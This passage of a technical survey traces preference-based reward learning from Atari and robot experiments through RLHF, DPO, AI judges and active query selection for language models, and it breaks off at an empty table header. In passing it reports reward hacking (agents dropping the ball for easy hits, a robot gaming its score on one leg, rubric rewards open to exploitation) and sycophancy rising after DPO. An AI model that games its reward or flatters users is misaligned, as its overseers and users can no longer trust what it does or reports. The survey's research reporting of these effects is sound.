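A beginner that acts at random shows the respondent very little. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring at all, so early clips contain almost nothing to prefer. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, dealt with this by adding recordings of an expert player, between three and nine games' worth for each title:

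1. The policy first learns to imitate the expert.
2. The system records the imitator playing, and the respondent compares up to 500 pairs of clips.
3. The reward model trains on these labels. In one version it also gets two free labels per query, by pairing each of the two clips with a clip of the expert and assuming that the expert's is better.
4. The policy trains against the reward model, while the respondent labels new clips at a decreasing rate.

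Across nine games, the researchers compared budgets of 1,133 to 6,800 labels, most of them simulated. At 750 labels an hour, the largest budget would take a person about nine hours. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, labels alone produced no progress. On Qbert, agents trained with demonstrations and the smallest label budget outperformed agents trained with the largest budget and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

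Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played poorly and copying the expert held the policy back. In Private Eye, imitation worked well, but adding preference labels made the result much worse unless the system also used the free labels.

Human labels were less useful than in 2017. They produced better results than simulated labels only on Beamrider, and clearly worse results on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes, which affected 5% to 10% of labels, explain little of this gap except on Montezuma's Revenge. A larger problem was that people tried to coach the policy. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the policy sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not do, and the policy became passive.

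Ibarz and colleagues also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm, to one that stores past experience and reuses it. Without demonstrations, the two systems scored as follows with simulated labels:

| Game | 2017 algorithm, 5,500 labels | 2018 algorithm, 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 |
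| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 |

Neither algorithm is better on every game, and on most games the choice of algorithm affects the score more than halving the number of labels does. A poor score can therefore be due to the reinforcement learning rather than the reward model.

### Fewer labels through exploration and reuse

Expert demonstrations are often unavailable, which was the reason for preference queries in the first place. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, instead had the robot explore by itself before anyone answered a question. For its first 10,000 steps, the robot earns a reward for being somewhere new:

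r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖,

where sₖ is the k-th nearest of the states it has already visited. In a familiar region that neighbour is close and the reward is low. By the time the questions start, the robot has a varied set of movements to show.

PEBBLE also needs less new experience because it reuses old experience. The 2017 system discarded experience after learning from it, because the rewards attached to it would soon be out of date. PEBBLE keeps all of it and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. Suppose a robot stumbled forward early in training, when the reward model gave no reward for doing so. Once new labels show that the person wants forward motion, the stumble becomes a useful example, and the robot doesn't have to repeat it.

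With 1,400 simulated labels, PEBBLE performed as well on three walking and running tasks as the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 system performed worse than its own true-reward benchmark, even with as many as 2,100 labels. On Quadruped, a four-legged walking task, recalculating the rewards improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further.

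Robot-arm tasks needed far more labels. The budgets ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 for the two most demanding tasks, including opening a drawer. A person labeling at 750 an hour would take about 67 hours to provide 50,000 labels.

Lee and colleagues also provided labels themselves, and taught the one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 labels, down from 900 in 2017. Nobody has compared the two backflips by a common standard, so the 18-to-1 ratio is only a rough guide to how much labeling was saved. In another test, a walking robot trained on a standard hand-written reward got the highest possible score by moving on one leg. With 200 human labels, it learned to use both legs.

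### Respondents who make mistakes

Most of these results depend on a simulated respondent that never errs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six kinds of respondent, each of which departs from perfection in at most one way:

| Respondent | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it errs more on close calls |
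| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however easy the question |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip contains enough of the desired behaviour |
| Tying | Calls clips equal if their rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The threshold for a tie can change during training. *RIME* (2024), which reuses these respondents, sets it at a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip. If that average is 25, two clips tie when their rewards differ by less than 2.5. As the policy improves, the threshold rises and the respondent treats larger differences as ties.

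Wrong labels often did serious damage to both PEBBLE and the updated 2017 system, but ties and skipped questions did not. On Quadruped, they even gave better results than perfect answers, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the reward model a distinction that doesn't matter. This supports letting people declare a tie or skip a question. Asking more of the questions early or late in training made little difference on most tasks.

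None of the benchmark's six simulated respondents makes the kind of error that caused the most trouble in the Atari experiments, in which people consistently answer according to a different goal, such as hitting the ball instead of scoring. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared simulated labels with crowd labels on three tasks in which a simulated body had to stand, walk or run. Simulated labels were a good substitute for human labels only in some circumstances. Human labels gave better performance early in training, but policies could perform similarly even when people and the simulated respondent often disagreed.

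### Where choosing queries helped

In later experiments, choosing queries by uncertainty helped on some tasks but not others. Ibarz and colleagues found that choosing by ensemble disagreement on Atari was slower than random selection and no better, and dropped the ensemble. In the PEBBLE experiments, neither disagreement nor entropy (choosing the pairs whose answers are hardest to predict) improved on random selection in the simpler running and walking tasks, Cheetah and Walker. Both made little difference when a robot arm had to close a drawer or open a window. They beat random selection on Quadruped and generally did so on the harder arm tasks.

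This pattern fits Clarke's explanation. He tested several possible causes of the mixed results on small tasks and found that what mattered was how many labels a good reward model requires and how often the policy produces informative clips. Selecting queries by a criterion helps little when a task needs so few labels that random queries soon supply them, or when hardly any clips are more informative than the rest. Wilson and colleagues saw the first case in 2012, when 25 random queries were enough for the acrobot.

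The benefit of choosing queries by disagreement also depends on how many labels the system already has. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested this method on recordings of a running robot, starting with 25, 50 or 100 random queries. It reports that disagreement always beat random selection, but by the most after 50. Twenty-five labels were probably too few to train an ensemble whose disagreements were informative, and 100 were already enough for a good reward model.

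*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) points to another cause. PEBBLE picks its clips from everything the robot has done. In a simple navigation task, the clips with the most disagreement mostly came from places the current policy no longer visited, so the answers improved the reward model where it didn't affect behaviour. Restricting queries to recent behaviour solved this and substantially improved results on standard robot tasks. Using even 20% of the queries on older behaviour made the results worse.

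This can't explain the disappointing results of 2017 and 2018, though, because both of those systems already took their clips from recent behaviour. The remedy can also produce a reward model that is accurate only near the current policy. Such a model is enough to improve that policy, but it may be a poor guide for a robot that later works somewhere else.

In the tests on Quadruped, uncertain queries led to more ties than random ones but still produced better policies. This advantage may not carry over to people, who may find close comparisons slow and frustrating, because the tests used a simulated respondent that doesn't tire of them.

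### Measuring uncertainty in a large network

Each member of an ensemble must be trained separately, so designers rarely use more than a handful. Members trained on the same labels can also make the same mistake, which makes their agreement misleading. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found such shared errors in reward models for language.

A full posterior over the network's weights would be better, but it is too large to handle. A small network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights. Even a normal distribution over them needs a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this by letting the weights vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, works like this:

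1. It trains the network on a small set of labels and saves the weights at each step.
2. It finds the 200 directions in which the weights moved most. Any network it considers from then on has weights θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the result of the first training, A contains the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. It keeps a normal distribution over z and draws 100 reward models from it.
4. It uses these models to find the query with the highest information gain, and asks it.
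5. It updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter replaces the curved Bradley-Terry formula with a straight line near the current estimate, so the posterior stays normal and the update takes a single calculation.

PreferenceEKF's filter needs only the latest label for each update, while an ensemble has to retrain on all the labels to avoid forgetting the old ones. This made PreferenceEKF about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks.

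Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 sets of recorded behaviour, with 60 simulated labels for each set. The sets included running robots, a robot hand twirling a pen and a ball in a maze. Averaged over the tasks, the method predicted new answers at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty. It kept its lead when every method used only five reward models, so the lead did not come only from using more models.

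Information gain was the only selection criterion with which all five methods did at least as well as with random queries. With disagreement or entropy, the criteria used in most of the earlier experiments, at least one method did worse. Those criteria may therefore be part of the reason active selection has been disappointing.

### Robot learning from comparisons in 2026

More accurate reward models have not yet led to clearly better robots. When Zhou and Biyik used their learned rewards to train policies on the recorded behaviour, all the methods performed similarly, matching the true reward or falling slightly below it. Sixty labels were apparently enough for these tasks regardless of how the system measured its uncertainty, so it is still unclear whether the extra accuracy would help on harder tasks.

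*LEMUR* (2026), which trains robots for respondents with conflicting priorities, uses random queries by default. Choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large helped only modestly. The amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered significantly more. This agrees with the 2017 finding that longer clips provide more information per label, but a budget counted in queries doesn't include the extra time a person spends watching.

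Beyond simulation, PreferenceEKF gave favourable results on recordings of real robot arms, where attempts could be compared only by whether each had succeeded. It can also learn from camera images, but another network must condense them first because the computation needed for each update grows with the cube of the input's size. Nobody yet knows whether it would work for reward models as large as those used to train language models.

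The evidence is weakest for real respondents. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd, none of the five methods predicted the answers well, which they attribute to differences in what people wanted. PreferenceEKF assumes one respondent with one set of preferences. For one person teaching one robot, the most encouraging results are still demonstrations in which the researchers who built the system did the teaching, such as PEBBLE's backflip, learned from 50 labels.

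## From game-playing agents to language models

The robots and game players in the earlier experiments started out acting at random. A language model can already write fluently before anyone answers a query about it, because its developers have trained it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text. It can continue a prompt in many ways, but only some are what the user wants. In 2019, an OpenAI team that included three of the 2017 system's developers began using preference queries to steer language models towards those continuations.

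The language model is now the policy. A prompt replaces the starting state, and a response replaces the trajectory. The language model writes one token at a time, but the reward model scores only the finished response. Liu and colleagues explain that many methods therefore treat each prompt as a separate problem and the whole response as a single action.

The language-model studies kept the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to several options, and the separate reward model. But their reward model starts as a copy of the language model, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, so it can use what the language model has learned about text. The Atari reward model had to learn what the pixels showed from the labels alone. The language-model studies also penalized the language model for drifting away from its starting version during training, and they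 dropped the ensemble and the selection of queries by disagreement.

### Three studies, from story endings to instructions

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue stories in a happy or vividly descriptive style and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on Reddit summaries and label quality. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions, using prompts from OpenAI's customers to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

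| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Freelancers working through Scale AI | Contractors trained by the researchers | About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test |
| Query | Pick the best of four | Compare two summaries on a nine-point scale | Rank four to nine responses |
| Labels | 5,000 for a style, 60,000 for summaries | 64,832 | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
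| Collection | During training or all beforehand | Large batches, with retraining in between | Mostly before the reinforcement learning |
| Largest model | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |

Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019 that a few thousand labels were enough to change the style of a language model's story continuations. After training on 5,000 labels, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. A model trained on 20,000 labels was not clearly better. They suggest that style needs little data because such models can tell happy text from sad after very few examples.

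The method worked less well for summaries. Respondents chose the trained model's summaries over human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Respondents liked the first three sentences of the text even better. They had been told to penalise inaccuracy but given no instructions about copying, and they could check a copied sentence quickly. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that respondents had not judged the kind of quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

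Stiennon and colleagues responded by working closely with their contractors. Newcomers practised on comparisons that the researchers had already answered, and for some of these they immediately saw the researchers' choice and the reasons for it. Before each comparison, contractors wrote down how they understood each summary without having seen the post it summarized, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. Contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

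Stiennon and colleagues report that this careful labeling took thousands of hours. Even a total of 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison, while contractors in 2017 needed three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips.

Ouyang and colleagues got more comparisons from each reading by asking people to rank responses. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons. These comparisons share responses, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

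InstructGPT was trained in three stages. GPT-3 was first trained to imitate contractors' own answers to about 13,000 prompts. A reward model was then trained on contractors' rankings of responses, and finally the language model was trained against that reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the response should add nothing to the source, InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

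The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues say the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mainly their contractors and themselves. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. This rules out the possibility that the model had fitted only the first group's quirks, but both groups came from the same hiring services.

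### Why collection moved to batches

Asking questions throughout training had been essential in Pong, and Ziegler and colleagues first tried the same with text. Their system kept at least 1,000 queries waiting for respondents, paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule, and retrained the reward model 19 times. For story styles, this worked no better than collecting every label beforehand. It seemed to help with summaries, where the model trained with fresh labels won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat such runs many times, so some of the gap may be chance.

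Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless decided against collecting labels during training in future work. Labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning all ran at once, and a bug in any of them stopped the whole run. Quality control suffered most, because by the time Scale AI had identified a careless respondent, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They recommended instead collecting a large batch of labels, training the reward model, training the policy while the reward model stays fixed, and then collecting another batch of labels on the new policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach, which left time to check answers and talk to the labellers.

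Batches make active selection less useful but don't rule it out. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that methods for choosing a whole batch at once already existed. Yet all three studies sampled prompts and responses without ranking the possible queries by a selection criterion.

The likely reasons are practical. Choosing queries by disagreement between reward models had given mixed results on robots and games, and running several copies of a model with billions of parameters takes several times the computation of running one. The gain from better labels also looked small. In the 2020 study, doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by 1.8, so a selection criterion that made each label as useful as two would have added about one point. Developers also reuse labels to train later models, and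 labels for queries chosen to reduce one reward model's uncertainty may be less useful for training the next.

### The penalty for drifting

A reward model trained on a batch of labels is reliable only for text like the text in that batch. In 2017, new labels followed the policy as it changed. With batches, the policy has to stay near the labels, and a penalty in the training objective keeps it there. The model learns to maximise the average, over prompts x and its own responses y, of

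r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained would write response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

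Suppose the new model is 148 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain response. The natural logarithm of 148 is about 5, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.5. The response needs at least that much extra reward to offset the penalty.

The penalty also preserves fluency and variety. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a story and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty, a model trained for positive sentiment produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily". A bug later showed the effects of the reward and the penalty separately, because it reversed the reward but left the model regularised towards natural language. Because the instructions had told respondents to rate sexually explicit text very low, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The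 researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

All three teams optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO needs the model to write new responses throughout training. It also needs the reward model, the reference model and usually another large network that predicts future reward.

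### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can pursue the same objective using only the labels and the reference model. Their method, DPO, rests on an exact formula for the best policy. The derivation takes four steps:

1. **Write down the best policy.** For a given reward function r, take the reference model's probability of each response, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

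   π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

   where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response. To see that π\* is the best policy, solve this formula for r and substitute the result into the training objective. The objective becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π is π\*.

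2. **Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

   r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

   No computer can add up every possible response to find Z(x), so this formula is not yet usable.

3. **Compare two responses.** The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels:

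   P(y₁ over y₂) = logistic( β log [π\*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π\*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] ).

4. **Fit the policy to the labels.** Replace the unknown π\* with the model being trained, π, and use the same loss as for a reward model. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l,

   loss = −log logistic( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The first step is easiest to see with two responses. If the reference model writes each half the time and one has a reward 0.2 higher, the best policy with β = 0.1 writes the better one 88% of the time. With β = 1, the penalty for drifting from the reference model is ten times as large, and the best policy writes the better response only 55% of the time. The third step works because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the comparisons, and here that constant is the one term nobody can compute.

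Now take a single label with β = 0.1. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training, the log-probability of the chosen response has risen by 5 relative to the reference model and that of the rejected response has fallen by 5. The margin is

0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−5) = 1.

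The logistic function turns this into a predicted preference of 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. A rise of 5 in log-probability makes the chosen response 148 times as likely, but if the response is 100 tokens long, each token becomes only about 5% more likely on average.

The label's weight in training has also fallen, from 0.5 to 0.269, which is the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

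The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' changes in log-probability. If the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the rejected one's by 15, the margin would still be 1 and the loss still 0.313. DPO can therefore fit the labels well while making the preferred response less likely, in which case probability moves to responses that nobody has judged.

With models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On Reddit summaries, using the 2020 labels, people preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58% of the time. In a test with a known reward function, DPO earned more reward than PPO for any given amount of drift. The evidence on dialogue is more limited because the only PPO model that the researchers tested there did no better than the untrained model. They instead compared DPO with picking the highest-scoring of 128 responses. *A Survey of Direct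 Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with being much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

### Online DPO

Ordinary DPO works from a fixed set of labels, often about responses that another model wrote. As the model improves, those responses become less like its own, and the labels can't correct a bad habit that appears only during training. Online DPO returns to the query loop of 2017:

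1. The current model writes two responses to each of a set of prompts.
2. A respondent picks the better one.
3. The model takes a DPO step on these labels.
4. The updated model writes new responses to new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

The loss is the same as before, and only the source of the pairs has changed. The respondent now judges what the model would write, including its latest mistakes.

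These questions can be hard. In the 2020 study, two researchers agreed about 65% of the time on pairs of varied summaries from a single trained model, but about 80% of the time when one summary was written by a human and the other by a weaker model. If people give the answers, online DPO also brings back the scheduling and quality control problems that led Ziegler and colleagues to collect labels in batches. In 2024, Shangmin Guo and colleagues proposed a version in which another language model, which can answer immediately and at any hour, chooses between the two responses. A developer who wants human labels can compromise by collecting a new batch after each round of DPO.

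### AI judges as respondents

The simplest AI judge is a language model that reads a preference query written as text. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) gives its judge a conversation, two possible responses labelled A and B, and one principle. The judge must reply with only the letter of the response that better satisfies the principle, "regardless of how good the answer is from other perspectives". People still decide what counts as good, but by writing the principle instead of answering every query. Anthropic had already used AI feedback this way in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to make a model less harmful.

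Unlike the simulated respondents in the robot experiments, an AI judge has no true reward function to consult, so it guesses what people would prefer. The usefulness of its answers depends on how well they match people's actual preferences.

Rafailov and colleagues checked this for GPT-4 on pairs of summaries. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% or 70% of the time, depending on the wording of the query, and people agreed with one another 65% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important information better, and 54% of the time when also asked which was more concise. People chose them 58% of the time. With the simpler query, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

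A developer using the first query would have picked the other training method, and repeating the query would not have exposed the bias. So a sample of human labels is useful even when a program answers nearly all the queries, because developers can use it to tell which wording to trust. AI judges are also a poor substitute for people when the question is about one person's taste, as in the earlier study of personal chatbot replies.

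### What post-training rests on in 2026

In 2022, human rankings supplied the entire reward for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. Recent reports from developers of open models describe two major substitutes for such rankings in post-training, the developers' term for everything that follows next-token training. One is preference pairs that a program labels or constructs. The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code, so no one has to compare outputs.

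*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes reasoning models trained first by imitation, then with DPO, and then with verifiable rewards. To get DPO pairs with a clear difference in quality, the developers paired responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one and assumed that the strong model's were better. Further training to imitate the strong model's responses had made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on the same responses paired with bad ones improved it, apparently because the model could learn from the contrast which features matter.

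*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the pairs in an Olmo 3 pipeline:

| Source of the preference | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model assumed better than weak model | 125,000 | 48% |
| GPT model as judge | 125,000 | 48% |
| Conversations of several turns, built from synthetic context or a model talking to itself | 10,000 | 4% |

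At least 96% of these preferences therefore involved no human choice. The same study found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. People rewarding flattery, which critics often blame for sycophancy, can't be the direct cause here because people chose the preferred response in almost none of the pairs. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophancy than training on the strong-and-weak pairs alone.

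Verifiable rewards account for much of the rest. *K2-Think* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to nearly 92,000 prompts with checkable answers, in maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, and presents this as simpler and cheaper than RLHF. Such training improves the qualities a program can check, but the Olmo 3 results suggest that it can erode others. The table gives two scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model at successive training stages. The first comes from a maths competition, and the second comes from an AI judge comparing the model's chat responses with another model's.

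| After | Maths (AIME 2025) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 66.2 | 69.1 |
| DPO | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| Verifiable rewards | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| Much longer training with verifiable rewards | 78.1 | 69.1 |

The last stage, training with verifiable rewards, erased all of the chat gain from DPO. The smaller 7-billion-parameter model's chat score rose slightly after that stage, so the loss is not inevitable.

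For tasks that no program can check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the usual reward model with an AI judge that follows a rubric, a written list of criteria. The model being trained is also the judge, and its developers train it to do the tasks and to judge them at the same time. They say this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations" but give no number. They use simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to check.

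The figures in these reports can't be combined into one percentage for all of post-training, because the unit is pairs in one stage and prompts in another, and a prompt that a model attempts hundreds of times may matter more than many pairs. In the open models described here, human comparisons have clearly shrunk from the main source of feedback to a small one. Companies with far more users to ask, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, may use a different mix of feedback.

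Human comparisons can also teach a system what to check. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric for each research question. An AI judge scores two reports by the rubric, and the model earns a reward if the report that people preferred scores higher. The model also earns rewards for correct formatting and for an AI judge's opinion of the rubric, but only the first reward depends directly on human comparisons. The finished rubrics can then be used to grade any number of new reports without further labels. But a rubric is still a stand-in for what people want, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that it can become easier to exploit as the model being graded adapts to it.

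## Whether active selection pays off for language models

The language-model studies of 2019 to 2022 did not use a selection criterion, partly because active selection had given mixed results on robots and games. Three studies from 2026 tested active selection directly on language models, and their conclusions range from a tenfold saving in labels to no consistent benefit. In all three, a program answered the queries in place of a person.

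### Reward models that represent their own uncertainty

An epistemic neural network estimates its own uncertainty, which an ordinary reward model does not. It takes an extra input, z, and estimates the reward for response y to prompt x as r(x, y | z). Each value of z gives one plausible reward function, and the spread between these functions' estimates measures the uncertainty that more labels could remove.

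In practice, z usually picks one member of an ensemble. To save computation, the members share one large network and each adds a small network, called a head, on top. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, put ten heads on Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. Heads trained on the same labels tend to become alike, so the researchers penalised each one for moving away from its random starting point. The ensemble predicted single answers about as well as an ordinary reward model, but was much better at predicting several answers jointly, which depends on how one answer should change the prediction for another.

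For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses and the system picked two to compare. The simulated respondent was a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro. The researchers tested four ways to pick the pair:

- Passive exploration takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax takes the pair on which the heads' predicted preferences vary most.
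- Double Thompson sampling draws two heads at random and takes the favourite response of each.

The researchers trained only the reward model. To test it, they had it pick the best of 100 new responses, then measured how often the simulated respondent preferred this pick to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many queries to match the performance of passive exploration after 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept refining its estimates of responses already known to be poor.

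### A tenfold saving and where it came from

A Google DeepMind team then trained the language model as well. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 200,000 varied prompts and a simulated respondent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared four versions of RLHF:

| Version | When the models learn | Which two responses the respondent compares |
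|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels are in | Two random responses from the original model |
| Periodic | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 labels | Two at random from 16 by the current model |
| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | The most informative two of 16 by the current model |

The information-directed version uses an ensemble of 100 heads, which adds less than 5% to the reward model's size. Like infomax, it selects the pair for which the heads' predicted preferences have the highest variance, a measure of disagreement also used in query by committee. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative, the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral", so a preference between them helps determine what the answer should be. The lowest-variance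 pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which differ only in wording.

After each batch, the reward model learns from the labels and the language model learns from the reward model. Suppose the reward model gives response Y a probability p of beating response Y′. The language model changes its parameters θ in proportion to

(p − ½ + ε) ∇ log π(Y|x),

with a penalty for moving away from a running average of its recent versions. Here ∇ log π(Y|x) is the direction that makes Y more likely, and ε is a small positive number that the researchers call an affirmative nudge. Each pair is used in both orders. If p is 0.6 and there is no nudge, the signal is +0.1 for Y and −0.1 for Y′. With ε = 0.02, the signals become +0.12 and −0.08.

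The nudge makes updates that raise a response's probability slightly stronger than updates that lower it. Without it, online training improved the model for a while and then made it much worse. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model limited the damage, but neither worked as well as the nudge. A plausible reason for the decline is that lowering a response's probability shifts probability to text that nobody has judged, which can also happen in DPO.

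The information-directed version matched offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. This tenfold difference can't be credited to active selection alone, because the two versions differ in how often the models are updated as well as in how the system chooses its questions. Comparing the information-directed version with the online version isolates the choice of questions, since both use the same update schedule, nudge and number of candidate responses. The information-directed version did better, but Asghari and colleagues plot the two curves without stating how many fewer labels it needed.

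They also project that a million labels would do the work of a billion, a 1,000-fold saving. This comes from fitting a curve to each version's win rate against the original model after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are fitted to the results. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the experiments used, and the formula assumes that every version's win rate keeps climbing towards 100%. In the 2024 experiments, the curves appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models. If either curve levels off in the same way, the true ratio could be very different from 1,000.

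### Criteria that did worse than random

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) examines which pairs of responses make the best training data. The researchers had 30 open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, respond to about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of 20 heads estimated the reward of each response, and a selection criterion picked two responses per prompt. A large Qwen model scored both for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the one with the higher average was labeled as preferred. The researchers then used the labels to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

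Suppose the ensemble gives these estimates for four responses to a prompt:

| Response | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| C | −1.0 | −1.3 to −0.7 |
| D | 0.0 | −1.0 to 1.0 |

This study's version of infomax picks C and D, the pair whose predicted preference has the widest range. The chance of C winning could be anywhere from 9% to 57%. Double Thompson sampling draws a value from each range and looks for likely winners, so it picks A and B. MaxMinLCB, another dueling-bandit rule, picks the same pair.

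The researchers proposed two criteria for finding pairs with a large gap in quality instead. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a value for each response and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference between the top of one response's range and the bottom of the other's. In this example, DeltaUCB picks A and C, with a difference of 3.6, and DRTS would usually pick C as the weaker response too.

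The table shows what each criterion picked and how much the trained models improved. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 0.506. The researchers treat differences below 0.008 in the DPO column, or below 0.02 in the last column, as noise.

| Criterion | Judge's score for the better response (1 to 5) | Judge's score for the worse response | Gain from DPO | Gain for the reward model |
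|---|---|---|---|---|
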